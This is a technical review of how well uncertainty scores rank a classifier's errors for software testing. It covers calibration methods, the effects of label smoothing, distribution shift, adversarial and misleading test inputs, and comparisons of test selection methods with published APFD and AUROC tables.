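Histogram binning calibrates a network by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. In the example with three bins, the 50 most confident predictions would all get 0.90, the next 30 would get 0.70 and the last 20 would get 0.55. The ECE on those data falls to zero, but the order within each bin is lost and the AUROC becomes 0.71, regardless of its earlier value. A tester whose budget ends inside a bin has to choose at random among that bin's predictions. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason. They also cite a 2024 study in which histogram binning, and two methods that rescale each class's logit separately, consistently lowered AUROC.

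Selective scaling uses two temperatures. As *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes it, a small extra network uses the output probability to classify each prediction as right or wrong. Predictions classified as wrong usually get a temperature above 1, and the others get 1 or less. This widens the confidence gap between the two groups. But on a two-class task, the extra network's only input is the one probability that the tester already has. If it classifies the less confident predictions as wrong, the ranking by confidence does not change.

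### Training methods that improve calibration

Zhu and colleagues tested whether better calibration during training helps to detect errors. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each setting, with ordinary training and with five methods that others had shown to improve calibration:

- mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels;
- label smoothing, which moves a small part of each label's weight from the true class to all the classes equally;
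- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly;
- CS-KD, which penalises differences between the outputs for images of the same class;
- an L1 penalty on the size of the logits.

The calibration did improve. For ResNet110, a convolutional network, mixup lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 2.97% and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. The AUROC of the maximum probability did not improve for any of the four networks:

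| Network (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CS-KD | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

Focal loss did little harm, but label smoothing worsened results by 0.06 to 0.09. The ResNet110 networks with ordinary training, mixup and label smoothing had similar error rates (roughly 6%, judging by the published risk-coverage figures), so the harm comes from the ranking. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing did less harm, about 0.01 to 0.02 on three of the networks. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet showed a similar pattern of harm.

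Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how these methods correct overconfidence. A network is usually overconfident on average, and the methods lower its confidence in every prediction, including correct ones that deserve high confidence. The confidences of right and wrong predictions then overlap more. With label smoothing, the ECE fell over all test images but rose over the correctly classified ones.

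Another of their measures is the share of errors still accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 it was 45% with ordinary training, 41% with mixup and 45% with label smoothing. A tester who labels the least confident predictions first and stops when 5% of the correct predictions have turned up, after roughly 800 of 10,000 images, therefore finds 55%, 59% and 55% of the errors. For a tester with a small labeling budget, the three rankings are about equally good. Nearly all the lost AUROC comes from the remaining errors, which are ranked much deeper among the confident predictions. AURC gives such errors extra weight, and label smoothing raised it from 0.010 to 0.025.

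*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many methods for spotting inputs unlike the training data make ordinary errors harder to detect.

### Why label smoothing harms the ranking

With k classes and a smoothing strength α, label smoothing changes the training target for the true class from 1 to 1 − α + α/k, and the target for every other class from 0 to α/k. This compresses all the target probabilities in the same way, so a network that learned the targets perfectly would rank its inputs exactly as before.

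Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, locate the problem in inputs that the network has not learned perfectly. They compared the gradients of the two losses, which determine how far each training step moves each logit. For the largest logit, label smoothing adds a downward push of

α × (1 − P − 1/k)

where P is the true chance that the prediction is wrong. Suppose that α is 0.1, there are 1,000 classes, and the network has the same confidence in two predictions. If one has a 5% chance of being wrong, the push on its largest logit is 0.095. If the other has a 60% chance, the push is 0.040. Smoothing therefore lowers the confidence of the probably correct prediction more than twice as strongly, and the likely error moves up the confidence ranking. The push is also proportional to α, so more smoothing should do more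 harm.

To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, varying only the smoothing strength α. They left out mixup and similar methods because these also change the labels. They did the same with a network that labels every pixel in images of street scenes. In every case, once the network rejected more than a modest share of inputs, smoothing raised the error rate among the accepted predictions, and a larger α raised it further. When all predictions were accepted, smoothing sometimes gave slightly fewer errors, which is why developers use it. To keep the error rate at or below 1%, the smoothed ImageNet networks had to reject almost all inputs.

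Xia and colleagues then found that label smoothing made the most confident predictions less reliable on a mix of ImageNet photographs and drawings of the same classes, which the networks classified less accurately. Among the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, the ResNet-50 got 1.8% wrong with ordinary training and 10.0% wrong with label smoothing at α = 0.3. For the transformer, the figures were 1.4% and 6.0%.

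Label smoothing had a weaker effect on two small datasets of customer records, and Xia and colleagues attribute this to the data being easier to learn. The gradient argument describes training, and only the experiments support extending it to new images. Still, it explains why some accurate ImageNet classifiers rank their errors badly, which had puzzled earlier researchers. Many of these classifiers were trained with label smoothing, which is so common for ImageNet that papers often don't mention it.

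### Training choices that help

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in one training method. Distillation improved both AUROC and ECE more than pretraining on a larger dataset, adversarial training or training with partly labelled data, and the students often did better than their teachers on both measures. Distillation and label smoothing both replace hard labels with soft ones, and Galil and colleagues don't settle why their effects differ. A plausible reason is that a teacher's probabilities vary with how hard each image is, while label smoothing softens every label by the same amount.

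Zhu and colleagues had more success with methods that look for flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the network's performance. They reasoned that a prediction stays correct under such changes only if it has a wide margin, so a flat minimum should separate right predictions from wrong ones. One method averages the weights from many points in training, and another trains the network to perform well even under the most harmful small change to its weights. With both together, ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.908 to 0.938 and its ECE fell from 4.14% to 0.50%, so calibration can improve without making the ranking worse. They also noticed that in ordinary training the AUROC can fall in the last phase while accuracy is still rising. The most accurate version of a network may therefore rank its errors worse than an earlier version did.

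In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking of errors most. All these choices produce a different network, so they don't help a tester who has to examine a finished one.

### Corrections after training

For a network that is already trained, the most useful changes are Cattelan and Silva's corrections to the confidence score. The best one subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p) and uses the largest as the confidence score. With a high p, the many small logits have little effect on the norm. The table gives their results, where lower is better.

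| Confidence score | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Maximum probability, T chosen for likelihood | 0.185 | 0.351 |
| Maximum probability, T chosen for ranking | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Largest logit | 0.338 | 0.768 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.202 | 0.169 |

Choosing the temperature to rank errors well improved EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking far more than choosing it to maximise likelihood, the usual method for calibration. Across all 84 classifiers, the average improvement was 0.037 with the likelihood temperature, 0.058 with the ranking temperature and 0.069 with the normalised logit, counting only improvements above 0.01. The normalised logit did not reliably improve calibration and sometimes made it worse.

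Xia and colleagues explain why normalisation works only on some networks. Among predictions with the same maximum probability, a label-smoothed network tends to have a higher largest logit when it is wrong, because smoothing pushed that logit down less. Normalisation lowers the confidence of these wrong predictions. In networks trained without label smoothing, the largest logits of right and wrong predictions are about the same at a given maximum probability, so normalisation made little difference.

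Cattelan and Silva also found that classifiers with very high confidences tended to rank errors well, and that those with more evenly spread probabilities gained most from correction. They had expected overconfidence to cause bad rankings, but concluded that underconfidence was the more likely cause. If a network gives 99% confidence to almost everything, a tester has reason to distrust the percentages but needs more evidence before distrusting the ranking.

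### What to check before trusting a network's scores

The training recipe is the easiest thing to check, especially whether it includes label smoothing or mixup. If the recipe is unknown, smoothing may still be visible in the confidences. With α = 0.1 the target for the true class is about 0.9, so a network whose most confident predictions cluster around 0.9 instead of 1 was quite possibly trained with smoothing. For such a network, the normalised logit is a good score to try first. A tester who has only the probabilities can use their logarithms in place of the logits, provided the probabilities have not been rounded.

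The tester should next find out whether the software that serves the network applies a temperature or another calibration step, and what data was used to choose it, since a temperature that suits one kind of data may not suit another. A temperature does not change the ranking in a two-class network, but it can in a network with many classes, where the tester can compare the rankings with and without it, as with any two scores, before paying for labels. If the software applies histogram binning, the tester should rank by the original probabilities instead.

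Testing whether the ranking works requires labels. Besides the AUROC on a random labelled sample, a tester should measure the error rate among the most confident tenth, where label smoothing harms the ranking. The tester can also use this sample to compare the logit gap with the normalised logit. Cattelan and Silva needed fewer than 500 labelled images to choose p almost optimally on ImageNet, and fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. They recommend keeping the maximum probability unless another score is clearly better. The chosen score's AUROC should be measured on separate labelled data, because part of its lead on the first sample is due to chance.

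## How distribution shift changes the ranking of errors

A labelled sample shows how well an uncertainty score ranks errors on similar data. Testers often have to rank data unlike any they have labelled, and the scores usually rank errors less well there. The drop ranges from almost nothing to so large that the ranking is no better than chance. APFD alone exaggerates the drop, because shift usually raises the error rate too.

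### Five kinds of shift

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* covers five kinds of shift. Four are covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. The fifth is label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Each shifted test set is half original data and half shifted data. The table gives an example of each kind, with the network's accuracy on the original and mixed test sets.

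| Shift | Example | Original accuracy | Accuracy on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | MNIST digits with added noise, blur and similar damage | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| Natural | digits from the separate EMNIST collection | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| Temporal | Android apps from 2018, for a malware detector built on apps from 2017 | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Label | MNIST with about 34% zeros and 2% each of sevens, eights and nines | 98.7% | 99.0% |
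| Adversarial | MNIST digits that an attack algorithm altered to cause errors | 98.7% | 50.1% |

Error rates on the mixed sets greatly understate the effect of the shift. Half of the Android set is old apps with an error rate of 0.8%, so the new apps must have an error rate of about 6.6%, eight times as high.

Label shift hardly changes the accuracy here, but it can still put inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier of film reviews was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and its probabilities are exactly right for that mix. It is then used on reviews of which 80% are positive, the proportion that the study used. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any review is positive are now four times what the network's output implies. A review with an output of 0.55 for positive is positive with a probability of 0.83, so the prediction is wrong 17% of the time. A review with an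 output of 0.80 for negative is positive half the time. The simplest uncertainty score is 0.45 for the first review and 0.20 for the second, so a tester labels the first review before the second, although the second is more likely to be an error. A tester who knows the new class shares can correct the order by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

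### Why confidence can fail on unfamiliar data

Training adjusts the weights until the output probabilities fit the labels of the training examples. It does not directly constrain the probabilities for inputs far from all of those examples.

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that earlier layers extract from the input. In a two-class network, multiplying the features by a constant multiplies the gap between the logits by the same constant, apart from a fixed offset. A gap of 2 gives a maximum probability of 0.88. Ignoring the offset, doubling the features raises it to 0.98, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.99995. An input far from the training data but well to one side of the decision boundary can therefore get a nearly certain prediction that no training example supports.

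Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe a second weakness. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, represents each image by 768 features, and the maximum probability reduces them to one number. For any given image, a small change to the features alters that number fastest in one direction and barely alters it in the 767 perpendicular directions. A shifted image can thus differ from the training images in ways that barely affect the score. The argument applies only to small changes, and it does not show that those with little effect on the score cause errors.

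Shift can also make a network less confident. Blur, for instance, may weaken the features that support the right class and so narrow the gap between the logits. The new errors would then move up the ranking, where a tester wants them. Which effect is stronger depends on the network and the data.

### Corrupted images and reviews

Weiss and Tonella repeated their comparison on test sets that mix clean and corrupted inputs. They took existing corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made their own for the other two datasets. The corrupted reviews contain typing errors, wrong autocompletions and badly chosen synonyms. The table compares Gini's APFD on the clean and mixed sets. Its fifth column gives the APFD the mixed set would have had if the error rate had risen but the AUROC had stayed the same, and the last column gives the AUROCs. Both columns follow from the relation between APFD,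 AUROC and the error rate in Section 3.

| Dataset | Error rate, clean to mixed | APFD, clean | APFD, mixed | APFD with unchanged ranking | AUROC, clean to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9% to 6.3% | 98.2% | 87.8% | 95.6% | 0.99 to 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.9% to 27.8% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 79.1% | 0.90 to 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8% to 35.3% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 0.80 to 0.79 |
| IMDb | 16.3% to 19.7% | 73.5% | 68.9% | 72.6% | 0.78 to 0.74 |

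The Gini ranking became weaker on all four datasets, but raw APFD is a poor measure of how much because it also depends on the error rate. APFD fell most on Fashion-MNIST, by 14 points, and about half of that fall came from the higher error rate. On MNIST it fell 10 points, and about three-quarters of that came from weaker ranking. On CIFAR-10 the ranking barely changed.

The mixed sets probably make the scores look better than they would on corrupted data alone. A score can do well on a mixed set just by detecting corruption, since the network misclassifies corrupted inputs more often. One coverage measure in the study counts the neurons whose output exceeds the highest value seen in training. Its APFD on MNIST rose from 51.3% on clean digits to 70.4% on the mixed set. That is no better than a score that put every corrupted digit ahead of every clean one and was otherwise random, which would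 reach about 72%. Detecting corruption may also account for part of the 0.90 for Gini.

Li and colleagues used corrupted Fashion-MNIST images from Weiss and Tonella's collection, apparently without mixing in clean ones. They measured an APFD of only 54.8% for Gini, although their network was more accurate on clean images. The different network may explain part of the gap, and the lack of clean images probably explains some of the rest.

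### Do adversarial inputs make the scores look too good?

Ma and colleagues' correlations rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 when they added adversarial images. Feng and colleagues also used such images to test Gini. Weiss and Tonella object that this gives output-based scores an unfair advantage over coverage and surprise. They argue that most attacks change an input only enough to alter the prediction, so a wrong class barely wins and other classes keep a fairly high probability. Gini, entropy, margin and maximum probability all measure this pattern, so they detect these errors easily. Weiss and Tonella add that attackers use the network's internals to design the changes, so the resulting images are poor evidence about the inputs that real users send.

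As evidence, Weiss and Tonella compare an APFD above 98% on adversarial digits, from the original Gini study by Feng and colleagues, with their own 87.8% on corrupted digits. The two figures are probably on different scales. An ordinary APFD above 98% is possible only if fewer than 4% of the inputs are errors, and a test set with many successful attacks would have more. Feng and colleagues rescaled APFD so that it equals the AUROC, and on that scale the result for corrupted digits is 0.90. That leaves a substantial difference of about 8 points, but it is smaller than the one Weiss and Tonella report.

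Adversarial inputs do not always favour these scores. Li and colleagues (2026) attacked each image with one of five algorithms, chosen at random, and built test sets that were half clean and half attacked. Gini's APFD was 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.3% on SVHN, all close to the 50% of a random order. An APFD of 50% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 at any error rate, and even if every attack succeeded, the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST would be at most 0.54. The networks were about as confident in their wrong answers on attacked images as in their right answers on clean ones.

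The type of attack may explain why. DeepFool, one of the five, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so the altered images should lie near a class boundary, as Weiss and Tonella expect. Others, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), keep increasing the network's error within a fixed limit on the change, and can push an image far past the boundary, where the network is confident again. Li and colleagues give no separate results for each attack, so this explanation is untested. It is also incomplete, because Gini did very well in *Empirical Insights* on MNIST digits altered by PGD and two similar attacks. On average, 118 of the 125 inputs it selected were errors, compared with 61 for random selection.

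On the larger networks, Gini's APFD was far above chance. It was 84.3% for the vision transformer DeiT on ImageNet-100, and for the language model BERT it was 75.8% on AG News and 82.7% on DBPedia. This could mean that uncertainty scores predict adversarial errors better on larger networks, but the attacks may instead have failed more often.

### When a study leaves out the error rate

Li and colleagues report each network's accuracy on clean data but not on the shifted sets. However, APFD cannot exceed 1 − π/2, where π is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies. The best method on DeiT's adversarial set reached an APFD of 85.1%, so DeiT misclassified at most 30% of that set. Half of the set is clean photographs, of which DeiT misclassifies about 11%. It therefore misclassified at most about 49% of the attacked photographs, so at least half of the attacks failed.

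The clean AUROC also gives the error rate at which a shifted set's APFD would imply no loss of ranking quality. With A for the clean AUROC, it is

π = (A − APFD) / (A − 0.5)

The ranking was better than on clean data if the true error rate was above this break-even rate, and worse if it was below. The table compares the break-even rate with the highest error rate that is consistent with the published results. For the first three adversarial sets, this maximum is the error rate if every attack succeeded. The other maximums come from the highest APFD that any method reached.

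| Dataset | Corrupted: APFD of Gini | Break-even error rate | Highest possible | Adversarial: APFD of Gini | Break-even error rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 87% | 82% | 51.6% | 96% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.1% | 41% | 55% | 49.6% | none | 60% |
| SVHN | 87.8% | 7% | 20% | 50.3% | 99% | 52% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.0% | 13% | 27% | 84.3% | 17% | 30% |
| AG News | 73.2% | 38% | 50% | 75.8% | 31% | 47% |
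| DBPedia | 80.7% | 25% | 36% | 82.7% | 20% | 31% |

The ranking certainly became weaker on both shifted versions of Fashion-MNIST and on the adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the break-even rate is above the highest possible rate. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC was at most 0.77, compared with 0.86 on clean images.

In the other eight cases, we cannot tell how much of the drop in APFD comes from weaker ranking and how much from a higher error rate. On corrupted SVHN, a rise in the error rate from 4.6% to 7% would explain the drop even if the ranking were as good as before, and a modest amount of noise could easily cause such a rise. On corrupted AG News, the error rate would have to rise from 6.6% to 38%, which would take much heavier damage to the text. Li and colleagues attribute the lower APFDs to the networks' reduced ability to capture patterns in shifted data.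 They may be right, but the APFDs alone don't establish this for these eight sets.

### Natural shifts on ImageNet

Shin and Kim report AUROC directly, which avoids the problem. They tested ImageNet classifiers on four kinds of shifted data:

- ImageNet-C has 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, such as drawings and sculptures.
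- ObjectNet is an independent collection of photographs whose makers deliberately varied the viewpoint and background.
- ImageNet-A contains ordinary, unaltered photographs, but its makers kept only ones that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong.

The table gives the AUROC of the maximum probability, with the ImageNet-C results averaged over its 75 test sets.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
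|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Every network's uncertainty scores ranked errors less well on every kind of shifted data, but the drop in AUROC was moderate except on ImageNet-A. Artificial corruption lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, and the new photographs in ObjectNet lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07. In the earlier example, where 10,000 of 50,000 images are errors and 10,000 images can be labeled, a fall in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.82 lowers the number of errors found from about 6,300 to about 5,400.

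The results on ImageNet-A are much worse, and for ResNet-50 they are hardly better than chance. The dataset's creators chose its photographs for being hard, so they don't represent the images a classifier would normally process. The results still show how badly the ranking can fail on the hardest natural images, which may matter to someone testing for rare and dangerous cases.

The AUROC fell more on small images. On corrupted images, the average AUROC of two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.79, from 0.875 for the first and 0.885 for the second. The second network's AUROC was 0.84 with weather effects such as fog and snow but only 0.67 with noise. This network was more accurate than the first and ranked errors better on clean images, but it ranked them worse on noisy images. A high AUROC on clean data therefore does not guarantee a high one under a particular shift, and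 the network with the higher AUROC on clean data is not always the better one under that shift.

### Calibration under shift

The effect of shift on calibration has been studied at least since a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues, but much of the later work used only artificial corruptions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and camera-trap photographs from new places. They measured the ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the output probabilities and the true labels (1 for the true class, 0 for the others).

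Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better under shift when they fitted the temperature to the usual labelled data plus about a tenth as many texture photographs unrelated to the task. For single models, this improved calibration on the shifted data for every task, even the medical ones. But it worsened calibration on the original data for several tasks. Methods designed for shift were not clearly better than adding the photographs.

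Calibration can affect the ranking when a test set mixes old and new data. Suppose predictions on old data with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, while predictions on new data with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ranking by confidence would wrongly treat the old predictions as more likely to be errors. A single temperature cannot reliably correct this because it applies equally to both groups. A separate temperature for each source can correct the order, but this requires knowing where each input came from and having labels from each source to fit the temperatures.

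Training methods that improve calibration under shift can also harm the ranking of errors. Among the networks that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from scratch, those trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on very confident outputs had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when no correction followed training. On two of them, this combination halved the ECE of ordinary training. But Zhu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing harms the ranking of errors. Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure the ranking, so their best-calibrated network may not rank its errors best.

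They also found that networks that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on very broad data, were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. They traced this to the earlier training, not to the size of the models. Averaging the outputs of three networks also helped, and under shift it worked best to calibrate each network before averaging.

### A stable order of methods and a weaker ranking of errors

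*Empirical Insights* reports that the ranking of the test selection methods stays largely the same across kinds of shift. This ranking compares the methods with each other on the same data, so it can stay the same even when shift changes how well the methods work. The AUROCs above show that their performance does change under shift.

The four softmax scores stayed within 1.4 APFD points of each other on all 12 of Li and colleagues' shifted sets, so shift gives little reason to switch from one to another. On Weiss and Tonella's corrupted sets, these scores remained better than the coverage and surprise methods. But dropout, the worst uncertainty score on clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, was the best on the corrupted versions, where it beat Gini by 2.8 and 0.7 points respectively. On corrupted reviews it was again far behind. On Li and colleagues' attacked images, a simple neuron coverage measure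 reached 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 69.4% on SVHN, while the softmax scores were near chance. Methods that look beyond the output probabilities may therefore be more useful on attacked images than on ordinary data.

A tester can find more errors with a weaker ranking, because shifted data contain more of them. On Fashion-MNIST, Weiss and Tonella's error rates and the AUROCs above imply, again assuming normally distributed scores, that about 56% of the first tenth of the ranked images are errors on clean data and about 76% on the mixed set. In a random selection, 10% and 28% would be errors. The first tenth therefore contains nearly six times as many errors as a random selection of the same size on clean data, but less than three times as many on the mixed set. A tester who counts only the errors found will not notice that the ranking has become worse.

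Measuring the AUROC on a random sample takes fewer labels under shift, because errors are more common. Finding 100 errors takes nearly 12,000 labels on Weiss and Tonella's clean MNIST digits but about 850 on their corrupted ones, which have an error rate of about 12%.

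## Confident errors and signals beyond the output probabilities

Confident errors are mispredictions with a high maximum probability. Every score in Section 2 ranks them near the bottom, among the correct predictions, so a tester who can label only a limited number of inputs will probably miss them. Finding them requires other information, such as the network's internal features or its response to altered copies of the input. On ordinary data, several of these signals have predicted errors less well than the maximum probability, but adding one can help where the probability is unreliable.

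### Equal outputs, different features

Suppose the last layer of a two-class network receives two features. The logit of the first class equals the first feature, the logit of the second class equals minus the first feature, and the second feature affects neither. In the training examples of the first class, the second feature always lies between −1 and 1.

| Input | Features | Logits | Output | One minus the maximum probability |
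|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.02 |
| B | (2, 10) | (2, −2) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.02 |

If a network produces identical outputs for two inputs, one similar to the training examples and the other far from all of them, there is less reason to trust the prediction for the second. But any score that depends only on the output gives both inputs the same value. Switching from Gini to entropy or changing the temperature doesn't help.

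Real networks can discard much of the information in their features at this step. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 classifier turns 512 features into ten logits, and its probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between those logits, so the features can change in at least 503 independent directions without altering any probability. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the logits can preserve every feature of a network such as ViT-B/16, but the weakness of the maximum probability that Shin and Kim describe (Section 6) remains.

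A network can classify an input correctly even when its position in feature space is unusual, so a second signal like this helps only if errors and correct predictions with the same output tend to differ on it. The benefit is also limited on ordinary data, where confident errors are scarce. Gogulapati's classifier made 708 test errors, and only 8 of them were among the 5,000 predictions with the highest maximum probability. Confident errors are much more common on some shifted data. Kalita and Singh found that on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the average confidence of 14 networks exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points.

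### Test sets built to defeat the scores

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how test selection methods perform when a test set contains many inputs with misleading uncertainty scores. They compared eight methods with random selection on five image datasets, using two networks per dataset and a labelling budget of 10%.

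Hu and colleagues made the misleading inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the most promising versions. It changes pixels, brightness, contrast, blur or noise, within a limit. One set contained images that the network classified correctly but with high uncertainty. On the ten-class datasets, this meant a maximum probability of at most 0.5 and a gap of at most 0.01 between the top two classes. The other set contained images that the network got wrong with a maximum probability above 0.95, or above 0.5 on CIFAR-100. They added one set at a time to the original test data, each time adding as many images as the budget allowed them to label.

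The table gives the test-relative coverage (errors found, divided by the most that a method could find within the budget), averaged over the ten networks. The last column gives the share of the added confident errors that each method found.

| Method | What it ranks by | Original data | With uncertain correct inputs | Confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | output | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
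| Gini | output | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| ATS | variety among the top three probabilities | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Dropout | disagreement between repeated runs | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Surprise adequacy | distance to training data | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| PRIMA | response to altered inputs and networks | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| MCP | ratio of the top two probabilities, spread over pairs of classes | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
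| TestRank | trained model using logits and neighbours | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Random | nothing | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The plain scores performed best on the original data and worst on the altered data. With the uncertain correct inputs added, the maximum probability did worse than random choice. This happened almost entirely because Hu and colleagues selected those images for their high uncertainty and added enough to fill the whole budget. The experiment therefore shows how bad the failure can get, but not how often real test data cause it.

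Adding confident errors harms the rankings less than the paper's reported average drop of 39.8% in coverage suggests. On the first MNIST network, Gini's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.18. The network made 193 errors on the original data, so 0.92 means Gini found about 178. After confident errors were added, the budget was large enough to find 1,000 errors, so 0.18 means it found about 180. Gini therefore found the ordinary errors as well as before and missed all the new ones. The 39.8% also relies on original-data coverage of 0.93 for MCP and 0.76 for TestRank, which contradicts the 0.47 and 0.25 in the main comparison.

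No method found many of the confident errors. TestRank's average of 0.14 depends on a single SVHN network, on which it found 87% of them. Without that network its average would be 0.06, below random choice. The surprise adequacy results are doubtful because, on another SVHN network, the number of errors found fell from about 470 to 210 when errors were added to the test set. If each input's score stays the same, the number can't fall, because an added error can push an input out of the budget only by taking its place. Surprise depends only on the input and the training data, so something else in that experiment must have changed.

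### Removing noisy features

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trace some confident errors to features that contribute almost nothing to correct predictions but can raise the confidence of wrong ones. Their method, FAST, removes those features and recomputes the uncertainty score.

For each class, FAST takes training examples that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.9. It sets one feature at a time to zero, records how far the average confidence falls, and lists the features that cause the smallest falls. When a new input arrives, FAST sets the features listed for the predicted class to zero and recomputes the output from that layer onwards. A correct prediction should keep its confidence, while a wrong one that relied on the listed features should lose some.

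Across eight networks, FAST raised the average APFD from 82.95% with Gini to 85.43% on clean data, and from 71.18% to 73.61% on corrupted data. Removing random features with dropout gave 82.32% on clean data, so the choice of features mattered. But in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, FAST scored below Gini on all six clean datasets, by 6.3 points on ImageNet-100. Careless use of the method is unlikely to explain this, because FAST's first author also co-wrote that comparison. The benefit probably depends on the network and on the layer where FAST removes features.

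### Neighbours in feature space

Nearest-neighbour smoothing averages the network's output for an input with its outputs for the closest test inputs in feature space. Bao, Sha and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, as a simpler alternative to TestRank. They used ten neighbours and gave them half the total weight. If the network's output for an input is (0.98, 0.02) but its neighbours average (0.60, 0.40), the smoothed output is (0.79, 0.21), and the input moves up the ranking. In their experiments, smoothing raised the average APFD by about one point on both clean and corrupted data.

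Li and colleagues use the labelled training data instead. For each class, their method measures the distance from the new input to nearby training examples of that class and converts it into a density, which is high when the examples are close. On Fashion-MNIST, with 6,000 training images per class, their settings use the distance to about the seventh nearest example. Two scores follow from the densities:

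- The ambiguity score divides the estimated probability of the strongest rival class by that of the predicted class.
- The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class.

If one input lies 0.2 from the training examples of its predicted class and 0.4 from those of the rival class, and a second input lies 0.4 and 0.8 away, both have the same ambiguity when the classes are equally large, because the ratio of their distances is the same. The second input has higher atypicality because it is farther from the training examples of its predicted class. The method takes the logarithm of each score, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. On ImageNet-100, where each class has few examples spread over many features, the weight chosen for atypicality using a validation set was only 0.01.

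### Mutation, and a comparison on the same data

PRIMA borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program to check whether their tests detect them. It makes altered copies of the input and the network and records, for example, how many change the predicted class. A ranking model then learns from labelled examples which patterns go with errors. Hu and colleagues' uncertain but correctly classified inputs affected PRIMA less than they affected most methods, probably because the alterations left many of those predictions unchanged. PRIMA took between 3 and 66 minutes to rank a test set, while ranking the same set by maximum probability took under five seconds.

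The table gives the APFD (in per cent) that Li and colleagues measured on clean data. They could not run PRIMA on the transformer networks in the last three rows.

| Dataset | Gini | FAST | Neighbour smoothing | PRIMA | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 70.0 | 78.8 |
| SVHN | 88.7 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
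| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 87.0 | – | 87.4 |
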